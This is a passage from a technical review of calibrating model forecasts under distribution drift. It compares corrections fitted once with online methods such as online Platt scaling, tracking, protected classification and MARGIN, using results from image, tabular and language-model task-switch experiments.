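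Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups at once. The groups can overlap, such as photographs taken at dusk and photographs from a particular camera. Hu and colleagues cite several online algorithms for multicalibration and a 2026 proof by Collina, Lu and others that it takes at least order ε⁻³ steps. The lower bound that Hu and colleagues prove is a simpler version of that proof.

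Calendar months could also serve as groups, because the month is known when the system makes the forecast. This would prevent errors in March from cancelling errors in April. But if the guarantee weights each group by its share of the stream, an overall error of 0.01 over a year allows an error of 0.12 in a single month.

### Classes, labels and random outputs

The strongest results cover two classes. With three or more, Chen and colleagues' best rate for the average squared calibration error is about T^(−2/(K+1)), where T is the number of steps and K is the number of classes. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 at this rate takes 10,000 steps with three classes and 100 billion with ten. These figures apply to calibrating the whole list of probabilities. The top-class condition is easier because it reduces each case to whether the prediction was correct, but the two-class guarantees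 do not strictly carry over to it.

The proofs also assume that each label arrives before the next forecast. If labels arrive late, the surpluses that determine the random draws are out of date, and the opponent could exploit the delay. Missing labels are worse, because nothing then limits the calibration error of the unchecked forecasts.

Random outputs can be awkward to use because two identical photographs may get different probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.8. If the stewards drive out only when the probability is above 0.75, which photograph they check depends on chance. The algorithms draw between neighbouring grid values, so a finer grid makes the difference smaller. But in the hedging bound, a finer grid also adds surpluses to control, which requires more labels.

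Foster and Hart describe a deterministic alternative called continuous calibration. It replaces sharp bins with overlapping ones, so a forecast near an edge counts partly in each. The opponent then gains nothing from a threshold between 0.5 and 0.501, because both forecasts count in almost the same proportions. The method must solve a harder equation at each step than the randomised procedures do, and it does not guarantee a low K1.

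The smooth calibration error, which also ignores tiny differences between forecasts, can shrink faster than K1. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that its worst-case total is of order √T, which matches the best known algorithm. The average error is therefore of order 1/√T, or about 0.01 after 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The same rate holds for the distance to calibration, even against an opponent who adapts to the forecasts.

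## Experiments on corrections fitted once

Most research on calibration under drift uses fixed datasets rather than streams. Researchers fit a correction on held-out images similar to the training images, then test it on images that differ in a known way, such as blurred photographs or X-rays from another hospital. They call this difference a shift. The calibration error that remains after the correction is the baseline for online updating.

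In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison. They distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, at five levels of intensity. They also simulated drift in the data for an ad-click model by replacing some feature values at random. The table gives the median calibration error over the shifted test sets. The ensemble averages the forecasts of ten separately trained networks.

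| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Ad clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On the distorted images, temperature scaling gave better calibration than no correction, but worse calibration than the ensemble as the distortion grew. In the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, the calibration error was at least 0.180 with temperature scaling and at least 0.110 with the ensemble. On the ad clicks, temperature scaling increased the calibration error.

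### Older and newer networks

Hekler and colleagues repeated this kind of test on six ImageNet networks from two generations. They fitted the corrections on a tenth of the original validation images and kept them fixed throughout. The test data were 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images (19 kinds of corruption at five severities) and two sets of real photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 was collected later by repeating the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because an older network misclassified them.

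Without any correction, calibration error on ImageNet-V2 rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). Distribution shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which worsens calibration in overconfident networks but improves it in underconfident ones, such as the three newer networks.

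A correction fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the shift. It still helped the newer networks at the two mildest severities. But for EVA, temperature scaling raised calibration error by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction. More flexible corrections also did worse than no correction at those severities. For ConvNeXt, correction helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on the harder ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer benefited on both, though less on ImageNet-A. Even where correction hurt the newer networks, their corrected error stayed below that of the older networks.

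The more flexible methods, isotonic regression and spline-based maps, gave lower errors than temperature scaling on clean images, but the difference narrowed as the shift became more severe. For the Vision Transformer at severity 5, temperature scaling did better.

Recent architectures do not always show this pattern. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, corruption raised the calibration error of both, as it had for the older networks on ImageNet. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images. Anyone adapting a new network to a specialised task therefore needs to check the direction of its calibration error again.

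### Why one temperature is not enough

A temperature records how overconfident a network was on the images used to fit it. The right temperature changes when a shift moves accuracy and confidence by different amounts. The following example uses two imaginary two-class networks, each with the same confidence on every image in a given condition:

| Network and condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Best temperature | Confidence with the clean temperature |
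|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, clean | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident, light fog | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2.05 | 0.75 |
| Overconfident, heavy fog | 0.80 | 0.55 | 6.91 | 0.71 |
| Underconfident, clean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Underconfident, light fog | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Underconfident, heavy fog | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 0.79 |

For the overconfident network, the temperature fitted on clean data is too low in fog but still better than no correction. In heavy fog, it reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.16. For the underconfident network, the temperature fitted on clean data is below 1, so it raises every confidence. In light fog, this turns underconfidence of 0.05 into overconfidence of 0.05. In heavy fog, the best temperature is above 1, so the correction increases the error from 0.05 to 0.14.

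*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) tests this mechanism on networks that classify graph nodes. It derives a formula for the best temperature from properties of both the original and the shifted data. The predicted temperatures correlated with the best ones at 0.99 and differed from them by 0.11 on average. A separate correction for each node, fitted on the original data, fails in the same direction as a single temperature because both are right only for the original conditions.

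### Cloud over satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on general photographs, and one was a random baseline. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. For each encoder and each of four datasets, they fitted a temperature on 400 clean images. They then added synthetic cloud at five severities, covering from about 20% to 100% of the pixels.

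On clean images, the average error was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for the general ones. At cloud severity 3 it was far higher, and temperature scaling hardly changed it. The ensemble figures below average the changes that Lehmann and colleagues give for each encoder:

| Encoders | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.400 | 0.403 | about 0.36 |
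| General | 0.241 | 0.251 | about 0.23 |

The averages combine large improvements and large deteriorations. At severity 3, temperature scaling lowered the error of one satellite encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066, to a still very high 0.52. It raised the error of a general encoder, Swin-Tiny, by 0.069, from 0.09 to 0.16. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated encoder under cloud. A temperature below 1 would produce such a rise.

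Whether temperature scaling helped also depends on the measure. At the highest severity, it slightly increased the average calibration error but reduced the average log loss by about 0.31. Without Prithvi, the reduction in average log loss is less than 0.01.

The ensembles helped less than those of Ovadia and colleagues, probably because their members' predictions could differ less. Each ensemble had five linear classifiers that shared one encoder, whereas Ovadia and colleagues used ten whole networks. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the error by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

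Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process had a larger effect. A Gaussian process keeps a probability distribution over possible classifiers, so it accounts for uncertainty about which is right. It roughly halved the error under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled the error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. At the highest severity, the average error without correction is about 0.50, so halving it removes about 0.25, while the error added on clean images is about 0.07. On these figures, the Gaussian process lowers the average error across the two conditions only if more than about a fifth of the images are heavily clouded.

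As well as worsening calibration, cloud reduced average accuracy from 84% on clean images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence would raise accuracy on the rest. The gain fell to about zero as the cloud thickened. A correction updated on new labels could lower the classifier's confidence to match its accuracy, but it could not restore the lost ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

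### A move to another hospital

Synthetic cloud only approximates real drift. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested a real change of hospital system. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR, for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. The four temperatures, fitted on only 202 images, were between 0.75 and 0.82, so the networks appeared underconfident at the original hospital.

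At the new hospital, the temperatures changed the calibration error by at most 0.006. They raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four cases, for example from 0.721 to 0.764, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a safety problem. But any temperature below 1 has this effect, so the result follows from the fitted temperatures alone. The Brier score, which is a fairer test, rose by 0.001 to 0.005 in three cases and did not change in the fourth, and the confidence intervals overlap.

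The largest error, 0.181 for one network's forecasts of fluid, was the same before and after temperature scaling. Part of it may be a bias that temperature scaling can't remove. Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain diagnoses as positive in training but left them out of the tests at the new hospital. This could make the forecasts too high there, which would call for Platt scaling.

### Fitting the correction on other data

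The corrections may have failed because they were fitted on too narrow a set of images. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) proposes adding random amounts of noise to the validation images before fitting, and reports lower overall error under drift for every type of correction tested. The weakness is that the noise has to resemble the drift that later occurs.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a form of exposure that does not require guessing the drift. They compared five training losses and ten corrections across 420 networks and eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and camera traps in new places. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to some calibration sets. These photographs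 were equal to about 10% of the set, and their labels gave every class the same probability.

For single networks, this exposure gave the lowest calibration error under shift on all eight tasks, whatever the training loss. Roschewitz and colleagues ran the same corrections with and without the textures, which shows that the benefit comes from the exposure. They found no significant differences among corrections with the same exposure. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. Another method, which sets the temperature by how far an image lies from familiar ones, helped on some tasks and did harm on others.

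A small calculation suggests that unrelated pictures, which contain no information about the drift, help only by making the forecasts more cautious. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95 of 100 clean images and has a confidence of 0.95 on each of them and on each of ten textures. The textures count as half right, so the accuracy over all 110 images is 100/110, or 0.91. Fitting raises the temperature from 1 to 1.28, which lowers the confidence to 0.91. If fog later cuts accuracy to 85% without changing the network's raw confidence, the correction reduces the calibration error from 0.10 to 0.06, but on clean images it raises the error from zero to 0.04.

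The experiments show the same trade-off, with exposure sometimes substantially raising the calibration error on unshifted images. Exposure also often harmed ensembles of three networks, possibly because averaging had already made their forecasts less confident. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging. This gave lower errors under shift than fitting one temperature to the average, though fitting one to the average was better on unshifted images in several tasks.

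Exposure is not the only way to make a fixed correction more robust. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give each image its own temperature. They rank its confidence among those in the clean calibration set, and a lower rank means a higher temperature. If corruption lowers the network's confidence, more images get high temperatures, so the average correction grows without any new labels. The table shows calibration errors for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, with every correction but the last fitted on clean images only:

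| Correction | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.330 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.094 | 0.139 | 0.293 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.206 |
| Temperature by rank | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.099 |
| Method given shifted images | – | 0.054 | 0.156 |

The rank-based method had lower errors than a method that used samples from each shifted condition, so robustness does not require exposure to the shift. Exposure may still help, because the two methods differ in other ways. Temperature scaling was an unusually weak baseline here. It left an error of 0.094 on clean images, whereas Guo and colleagues reached 0.013 on CIFAR-100 with another network. The rank-based method depends on confidence falling under corruption, so it would not adapt to a shift that lowered accuracy but left confidence unchanged.

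### Training and pretraining

The training loss also affects how much calibration error is left to correct. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than certainty, with a penalty on very confident forecasts. Without a later correction, this combination gave the lowest calibration error on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them the error was half that of ordinary training. Once they added a correction, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

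Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, with or without a correction. A separate test suggested that this was due to pretraining rather than model size. The type of pretraining may matter too. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the satellite encoders had higher errors than the general ones at every severity of cloud, noise and blur, but similar errors on clean images. The two groups also differed in architecture and size, so the cause remains uncertain.

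### From fixed conditions to a stream

All these experiments compare separate test sets, each with its own fixed condition. The test sets have no time order, so the results cannot show how quickly calibration worsens or whether it recovers when conditions improve. The experiments used labels for the shifted images only to score the fixed corrections, so they also cannot show how many labels an online method would need to adapt, or whether it would adapt before the next change.

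The severity of a test set is also a poor predictor of the average error on a stream. If 5% of a satellite's images have cloud of severity 3 and the rest are clear, the average errors for the satellite encoders imply a calibration error of at most about 0.05 over all the images, although it is 0.40 on the cloudy ones. An updated correction could help to a degree that would depend on whether the cloudy images came together or were scattered through the stream. If they were scattered, a single temperature would have to correct both kinds of image.

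Most of the synthetic tests, including those with blur, noise and cloud, cover only covariate drift. Several of the tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues used include changes in class frequencies, but these occur together with new scanners or populations, so the effects are hard to separate.

Because a fixed correction can be worse than none, an online method that beats it has not been shown to make updating useful. For a network like EVA under severe corruption, an online method could have a lower error than the fixed correction and still have a higher error than the network's uncorrected probabilities.

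## Experiments with drift built into the stream

Researchers can test an online correction on streams whose drift they control. Gupta and Ramdas simulated some streams from formulas and made others by sorting real records. Petej rotated handwritten digits, and Hu and colleagues flipped the labels of cat and dog photographs. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, moved language models from one set of tasks to another and corrected the confidence the models stated with their answers.

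| Work | What produces the forecasts | Stream | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Ramdas | Logistic regressions and random forests | Simulations with 5,000 test steps, and four tabular datasets | Gradual changes of all three kinds, and records sorted by one input |
| Petej | A small convolutional network, and several simpler classifiers | 10,000 digits, and tabular data | Rotation of half the digits |
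| Hu and colleagues | A 40-layer DenseNet | 200,000 steps, made from 2,000 photographs | A 20% chance of a flipped label in the second half |
| Armstrong | Nine language models | 144 to 224 tasks after each switch | Harder tasks or stricter tests |

Gupta and Ramdas did not test any neural networks, so their results are at best indirect evidence about neural networks. Recalibration uses only a model's scores, whatever the model, but deep networks tend to give more scores very close to 0 and 1 than random forests do.

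### Drifts that a Platt map can follow

Gupta and Ramdas begin with three simulations of 6,000 steps each. They train a logistic regression on the first 1,000 steps, then use online Platt scaling to correct its forecasts on the other 5,000.

In the covariate-drift simulation, the input is a single number x. The probability of an event alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units of x. This relationship stays fixed while the centre of the inputs moves from 0 to 24. Near its training data, the regression fits well and online Platt scaling hardly alters its forecasts. Between steps 3,500 and 4,000, the regression's waves are out of phase with the true ones. No Platt map can correct this, and online Platt scaling helps only slightly, by making the forecasts less confident. In the last 500 steps, the regression predicts roughly the opposite of what happens. By then online Platt scaling has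 learned a negative slope, which reverses the forecasts and makes them accurate.

In the label-drift simulation, the share of events falls steadily from 95% to 5%, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. About 87.5% of the training cases are events, so by the end of the stream recalibration must shift the log-odds by about −4.9 but can leave the slope at 1.

The concept-drift simulation gradually weakens and then reverses the link between inputs and labels. The two event probabilities start at 0.1 and 0.9, meet at 0.5 after 5,000 steps, then cross and end at 0.58 and 0.42. The recalibration slope would have to fall from 1 to 0 and then to about −0.15 to correct a network that still forecast 0.1 and 0.9.

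Online Platt scaling adapted well to both of these drifts. But except in the middle of the covariate-drift stream, a Platt map can almost exactly supply the correction each simulation requires. The results are therefore good evidence that the updates can keep up as the required correction changes, but weak evidence that a Platt map has the right shape for drift in practice.

Two harder simulations, with ten inputs and a random forest, compare online Platt scaling with a Platt map refitted every 500 steps on all past labels. The refitted map had much higher calibration error, as expected, since it gives old labels the same weight as new ones. Adding tracking to online Platt scaling gave the lowest error throughout.

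In one of these simulations, the proportion of events rises from 50% to 90%. In the other, the direction in which the inputs vary most rotates by 180 degrees. Opposite directions describe the same spread, so the input distribution is furthest from where it started halfway through the stream and returns there by the end. This stream therefore tests how well a correction works both as the inputs drift away from their original distribution and as they return to it.

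### Records sorted by age, sex or place

The four real datasets concern bank clients who may open a term deposit, credit-card holders who may default, customers who may leave a company, and fetal health. Gupta and Ramdas sorted them by age, sex, location and an acceleration measurement, with some noise added to the order. They trained the base model on one end of the sorted data, for example the first 1,000 of 12,000 bank clients. Sorting by an input does not change the label probabilities given the inputs, so the drift is covariate drift by construction. Sorting by sex puts most of the change at one point in the stream, whereas sorting by age spreads it throughout.

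Gupta and Ramdas show their results mainly as graphs. Petej ran their public code with three base models (logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees), added protected classification and printed the numbers. The table averages the calibration errors over the three models:

| Correction | Bank | Credit | Churn | Fetal health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
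| Platt scaling, fitted once | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| Platt scaling, refitted on all past labels | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Online Platt scaling, then tracking | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Online Platt scaling, then hedging | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Protected classification | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
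| Hedged online Platt scaling, then protected classification | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Venn–Abers, then protected classification | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

Across all four datasets, the fixed correction removed about a quarter of the calibration error and online Platt scaling removed about 70%. Tracking lowered the error further on every dataset. Hedging, which has the stronger guarantee, lowered it further on two datasets and raised it on the other two. Hedging divides the labels among many more tallies than tracking does, and these streams are short.

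When Gupta and Ramdas shuffled the same records to remove the drift, the differences between the other methods shrank, but tracking on top of online Platt scaling still had the lowest error, so its advantage does not come mainly from handling drift. Tracking was probably correcting forms of miscalibration that a Platt map cannot fit. Online beta scaling, which is more flexible, also beat online Platt scaling in most cases, and the two with tracking added were the best methods in every comparison. The improvement reduced skill only slightly, with sharpness usually falling by less than 0.005. Changing the bin width from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 did not change the ranking.

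Used alone, protected classification did worse than online Platt scaling on all four datasets. It should adapt faster after a large, abrupt change, but it chooses among only a few maps. On three datasets its error stayed around 0.03 or a little lower, whatever the starting error, which is what a coarse set of maps would produce.

The combined methods had the lowest average errors. Over all the datasets, the hedged combination averaged 0.014 and tracking 0.017, a small difference reported without error bars. Petej did not try protected classification on top of tracking, so it is unclear whether protection would improve tracking, the best of the earlier methods. The combination with Venn–Abers, a correction based on isotonic regression, has the same errors for the three base models (0.011, 0.010 and 0.011) on the bank data as on the credit data. That may be a coincidence or a copying error,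 and someone should rerun the code before relying on that row.

### Rotated digits and swapped labels

Petej also tested protected classification on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The base model was a three-layer convolutional network. It classified 10,000 test images, the last 5,000 of them rotated by a fixed angle, in five repetitions for each angle. The comparison was with temperature scaling fitted once:

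| Rotation | No correction | Protected | Fixed temperature | Fixed temperature, then protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0198 | 0.0144 | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |
| 30° | 0.0240 | 0.0175 | 0.0260 | 0.0176 |
| 50° | 0.0499 | 0.0377 | 0.0581 | 0.0332 |
| 90° | 0.0806 | 0.0452 | 0.0919 | 0.0570 |
| Average | 0.0435 | 0.0287 | 0.0488 | 0.0304 |

Protection reduced the average calibration error by about a third, while the fixed temperature raised it. Log loss followed the same pattern, averaging 0.66 without correction, 0.79 with the fixed temperature and 0.54 with protection. The calibration errors look small partly because they are averaged over ten classes, most of which have probabilities near zero for any one image. Half of the images were also unrotated, which diluted the effect of the drift.

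One result conflicts with the theory. At 30 degrees, protection raised the average log loss from 0.2773 to 0.2777, a total increase of about 4 over 10,000 images. The guarantee allows a total increase of at most 0.69 if half of the starting weight is passive. The experiment may have started with less passive weight, or the program may treat probabilities near 0 and 1 differently from the theory.

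For further tests, Petej generated tabular datasets with between two and ten classes and altered half of the 1,000 test cases in each. One version removed a class from the altered half, another kept only cases with a low value of one input, and a third swapped class labels. The table shows the calibration error averaged over five kinds of classifier:

| Change to half of the test cases | No correction | Protected |
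|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0.035 |
| Restricted inputs | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| One class removed | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Labels swapped | 0.199 | 0.148 |

Petej altered the test cases and then shuffled them, so the distribution does not change partway through these streams. They test whether a correction can learn a new but constant mixture of cases, which is easier than following drift. Protection also helped when the test cases were unaltered, because some of the classifiers were poorly calibrated from the start.

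The error remained large after the swap because of the choice of maps. With two classes, swapping the labels of a random half of the cases makes the true probability 0.5 for every input. The smallest slope among the maps is 0.5, which lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.75, so protection reduced the classifiers' two-class errors only from between 0.37 and 0.46 to between 0.27 and 0.38. A map with a slope of 0 would correct this by forecasting 0.5 for every case. Online Platt scaling would also correct it, because it can reach any slope from 1 down to 0.

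### Flipped labels on replayed photographs

Hu and colleagues trained a DenseNet to tell cats from dogs, and it classified 89.6% of the test images correctly. They then replayed the 2,000 test images 100 times in random order. From the midpoint on, they simulated concept drift by flipping each label with 20% probability while leaving the network's forecasts unchanged. They compared the raw network with tracking (which they call calibeating), with their own two-objective recalibration algorithm, and with the two methods applied in sequence.

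A second experiment used CIFAR-100 and had no drift. It replayed 10,000 images 100 times, for a million steps:

| Correction | Cats and dogs, calibration error | CIFAR-100, calibration error | CIFAR-100, Brier score | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.233 | 0.559 | 65.5% |
| Tracking | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.515 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.553 | 64.4% |
| Tracking, then recalibration | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.512 | 63.5% |

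In the cats and dogs experiment, tracking lowered the Brier score by roughly the network's squared calibration error, K2². K1 was 0.154 and K2 is never smaller than K1, so the reduction was at least about 0.024. Recalibration also lowered the score slightly, although its guarantee only limits how far the score can rise. Using the two methods in sequence gave the best score.

Slow adaptation can explain nearly all of tracking's remaining calibration error. In a group with a 90% event rate, the label flips lower the rate to 74%. Tracking averages old and new labels, so its forecast for this group falls only from 0.90 to 0.82 by the end of the stream. Over the second half, the forecast is too high by 0.11 on average. This alone would give an error of about 0.055 over the whole stream, close to the 0.058 in the table.

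It is harder to tell how well recalibration adapted. Its error of 0.012 is for the whole stream, so errors in opposite directions before and after the midpoint would cancel out. Separate figures for the two halves would show whether this happened.

The replay also makes the task easier, because a correction that learns the event rate in a bin during the first few passes is then applied to the same images again. If 20 images fall in a narrow bin and the true event rate for such images is 80%, the rate among those 20 will typically differ from it by about 0.09. A correction that learned the rate among those 20 would be off by that difference on a stream of new photographs, but it is scored as correct on the replayed stream. The reported error bars are tiny because the 20 repetitions varied only the order and flips of the same photographs.

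Hu and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, which is poorly suited to flipped labels. A 20% chance of a flip turns a true probability of p into 0.2 + 0.6p, so calibrated forecasts must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A Platt map with no intercept that correctly lowers 0.90 to 0.74 would lower 0.99 only to 0.90, when the right value is 0.79. Methods that learn a separate rate for each bin do not have this problem.

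The CIFAR-100 Brier scores look more like the usual multiclass score, which adds up the squared errors for all 100 classes, than the top-class score the paper describes. A top-class Brier score equals K2² plus refinement. For the raw network, K2² is 0.075 and refinement is at most 0.25, so their sum cannot reach the reported 0.559.

### Task switches for language models

Armstrong studied systems in which several language models answer the same question and a coordinator decides which answer to trust. Each model outputs its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The correction method, MARGIN, treats this number as the forecast f and learns a separate correction for each model. The label y is 1 if the answer is correct.

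MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands and keeps two running averages in each, one for accuracy (A) and one for stated confidence (C). When a label arrives, both move a fraction r of the way towards the new values:

A ← (1 − r)A + r · y

C ← (1 − r)C + r · f

The corrected confidence is the stated confidence times the ratio of the two averages:

p = f · A / C, limited to at most 1.

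If a model has been right 60% of the time in a band where its average confidence was 0.90, its ratio of accuracy to confidence in that band is 0.67. Multiplying a new answer's confidence by this ratio corrects 0.90 to 0.60 and 0.75 to 0.50. The correction relies more on the model's overall ratio when a band has few answers. After n answers in a band, the band's own ratio has a weight of n/(n + 100), and the overall ratio has the rest.

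Armstrong set r to 0.04, so after a change the accuracy average gets halfway to its new value in 17 answers. Adapting this quickly makes the average noisy. If its true value is 0.6, it will typically be off by about 0.07 even when nothing changes.

Reacting faster to failures than to successes biases the average downward. If r is 0.08 after a wrong answer and 0.04 after a right one, a model that is right 60% of the time ends up with an average of 43%.

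In the main experiments, nine models first answered one set of tasks, with every answer checked, and then moved to another. Two switches went from short Python exercises (the HumanEval and MBPP collections) to the hard part of BigCodeBench, whose problems require longer programs. A third went from science questions to harder business questions with more answer options. Every method kept what it had learned before the switch. These are the calibration errors after it:

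| Correction | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | Science to business questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.187 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| Online Platt scaling (a variant) | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Event rate per bin, with gradual forgetting | 0.281 | 0.251 | 0.072 |
| Event rate per bin, latest 200 answers | 0.411 | 0.379 | 0.072 |
| Overall accuracy, latest 200 answers | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.069 |

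MARGIN beat online Platt scaling by 2.33 and 1.53 percentage points on the coding switches, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The difference on the business questions was inconclusive. On a switch from school to competition mathematics, MARGIN was ahead by 1.18 points, but the interval only just excludes zero. Armstrong also regraded the original programs from the Python exercises with stricter tests, which is a form of concept drift. On the regraded programs, MARGIN improved on the stated confidence but was not clearly better or worse than any of the other online methods.

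The online Platt scaling in this comparison differs from Gupta and Ramdas's method in two ways. It applies the sigmoid to the confidence instead of its log-odds, so it initially turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.71, and it takes plain gradient steps instead of Newton steps. The result therefore does not show that MARGIN would beat the original method.

The methods with a window of 200 answers had little chance to adapt after the coding switches, because each model gave only about 132 usable answers to the new tasks. When the stream ended, the window still held at least 68 old answers on average. The speed of forgetting seems to matter more than the rest of MARGIN's design. After the switch from HumanEval, MARGIN's error was 0.471 with r = 0.005, worse than every other online method in the table, and 0.104 with r = 0.08. Using a single band, or not borrowing between bands, changed the error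 by less than 0.001. But the faster rate increased the error when only the tests became stricter, so no single rate suited both large and small changes.

Without any earlier history, the ranking on BigCodeBench reversed. Online Platt scaling's error was 3.8 points lower than MARGIN's, and the errors of the methods with a window of 200 were 8 to 9 points lower. One likely reason is that MARGIN initially treats the stated confidence as accurate. After ten answers, the starting value still has two-thirds of the weight in MARGIN's accuracy average, whereas a windowed average uses only those ten answers. Armstrong does not claim to have isolated the cause.

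These errors may also be lower than those of a single system. Armstrong replayed the tasks in 100 random orders and combined the results from all orders and models in each bin before measuring the gaps. If one model is overconfident and another underconfident in the same bin, their errors cancel.

### Checking only the chosen answer

A coordinator that has to pay for each check may verify only the answer it chooses. Armstrong simulated this after the task switches by giving each method one label per task, for the model with the highest corrected confidence. The calibration error still covered all nine models:

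| Correction | Switch | All answers checked | Only the chosen model checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARGIN | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 0.130 | 0.465 |
| MARGIN | MBPP to BigCodeBench | 0.119 | 0.418 |
| Online Platt scaling (a variant) | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 0.153 | 0.555 |
| Online Platt scaling (a variant) | MBPP to BigCodeBench | 0.134 | 0.485 |

Much of the damage comes from having fewer labels. The 144 new tasks yield 144 labels, or 16 per model on average, which is about as many as MARGIN needs to get halfway to a new accuracy. They are also spread unevenly, because a model with low corrected confidence rarely gets another check and may keep an outdated correction for the rest of the stream. On the business questions and the mathematics, MARGIN's error rose from about 0.03 to about 0.09. The error did not clearly change when only the tests became stricter, since the old corrections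 were still nearly right.

MARGIN still had the lowest error of the online methods on the coding switches, but its error was above 0.4, which is too high to be much use to a coordinator. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking some of the other answers, but doesn't test how many checks would be enough.

### Effects on accuracy

Practitioners often choose temperature scaling because it preserves the top-ranked class. Most online corrections can change that class, which may raise or lower accuracy.

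In Gupta and Ramdas's label-drift simulation, a regression trained on data with 87.5% events still predicts an event for almost half of the non-events when only 5% of cases are events. From the simulation's formulas, its accuracy should then be about 53%. The ideal shift in log-odds would raise it to about 96%. Most of that gain comes from predicting the new majority class, since always predicting "no event" would be right 95% of the time. A negative slope can also raise accuracy, as it does at the end of the covariate-drift simulation.

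Hu and colleagues' results are mixed. On the cats and dogs data, the raw network's accuracy over the whole stream, including the flipped labels, works out at about 81.7%. Recalibration alone lowered it to 78.6%, while tracking followed by recalibration gave 82.4%. The guarantee limits the rise in the Brier score, but it doesn't prevent changes in the predicted class. Moving a forecast from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the class while barely changing the score.

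On CIFAR-100, all three corrections lowered accuracy, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. The procedure corrects the probability of the top class and rescales the rest. If a network gives 0.5 to "truck", 0.4 to "bus" and 0.1 to all other classes combined, and the correction lowers "truck" to 0.35, rescaling raises "bus" to 0.52 and the prediction changes. But the correction reflects only the network's overconfidence, not evidence that a bus is more likely than a truck. Keeping the network's predicted class and taking only the confidence from the correction would avoid the loss of accuracy. With two classes and severe drift, however, the same rule would lose the gains from a shift or a negative slope.

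When several models answer the same question, recalibration can change which answer is chosen without changing any model's answer. In separate tests with 18 models and no earlier history, Armstrong chose the answer with the largest total confidence. Correcting the models' stated confidence raised the share of correct choices from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench and from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP, with no clear change on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench, among pairs of models in which exactly one was right, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time before correction and 63% after.

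Part of the BigCodeBench gain depends on how the coordinator breaks ties. With stated confidence, the leading answers tied on 78.5% of tasks. Breaking ties at random would reduce the gain from 14.0 to 12.8 points. Armstrong did not show that voting beats using the best single model.

### Which drifts the methods followed

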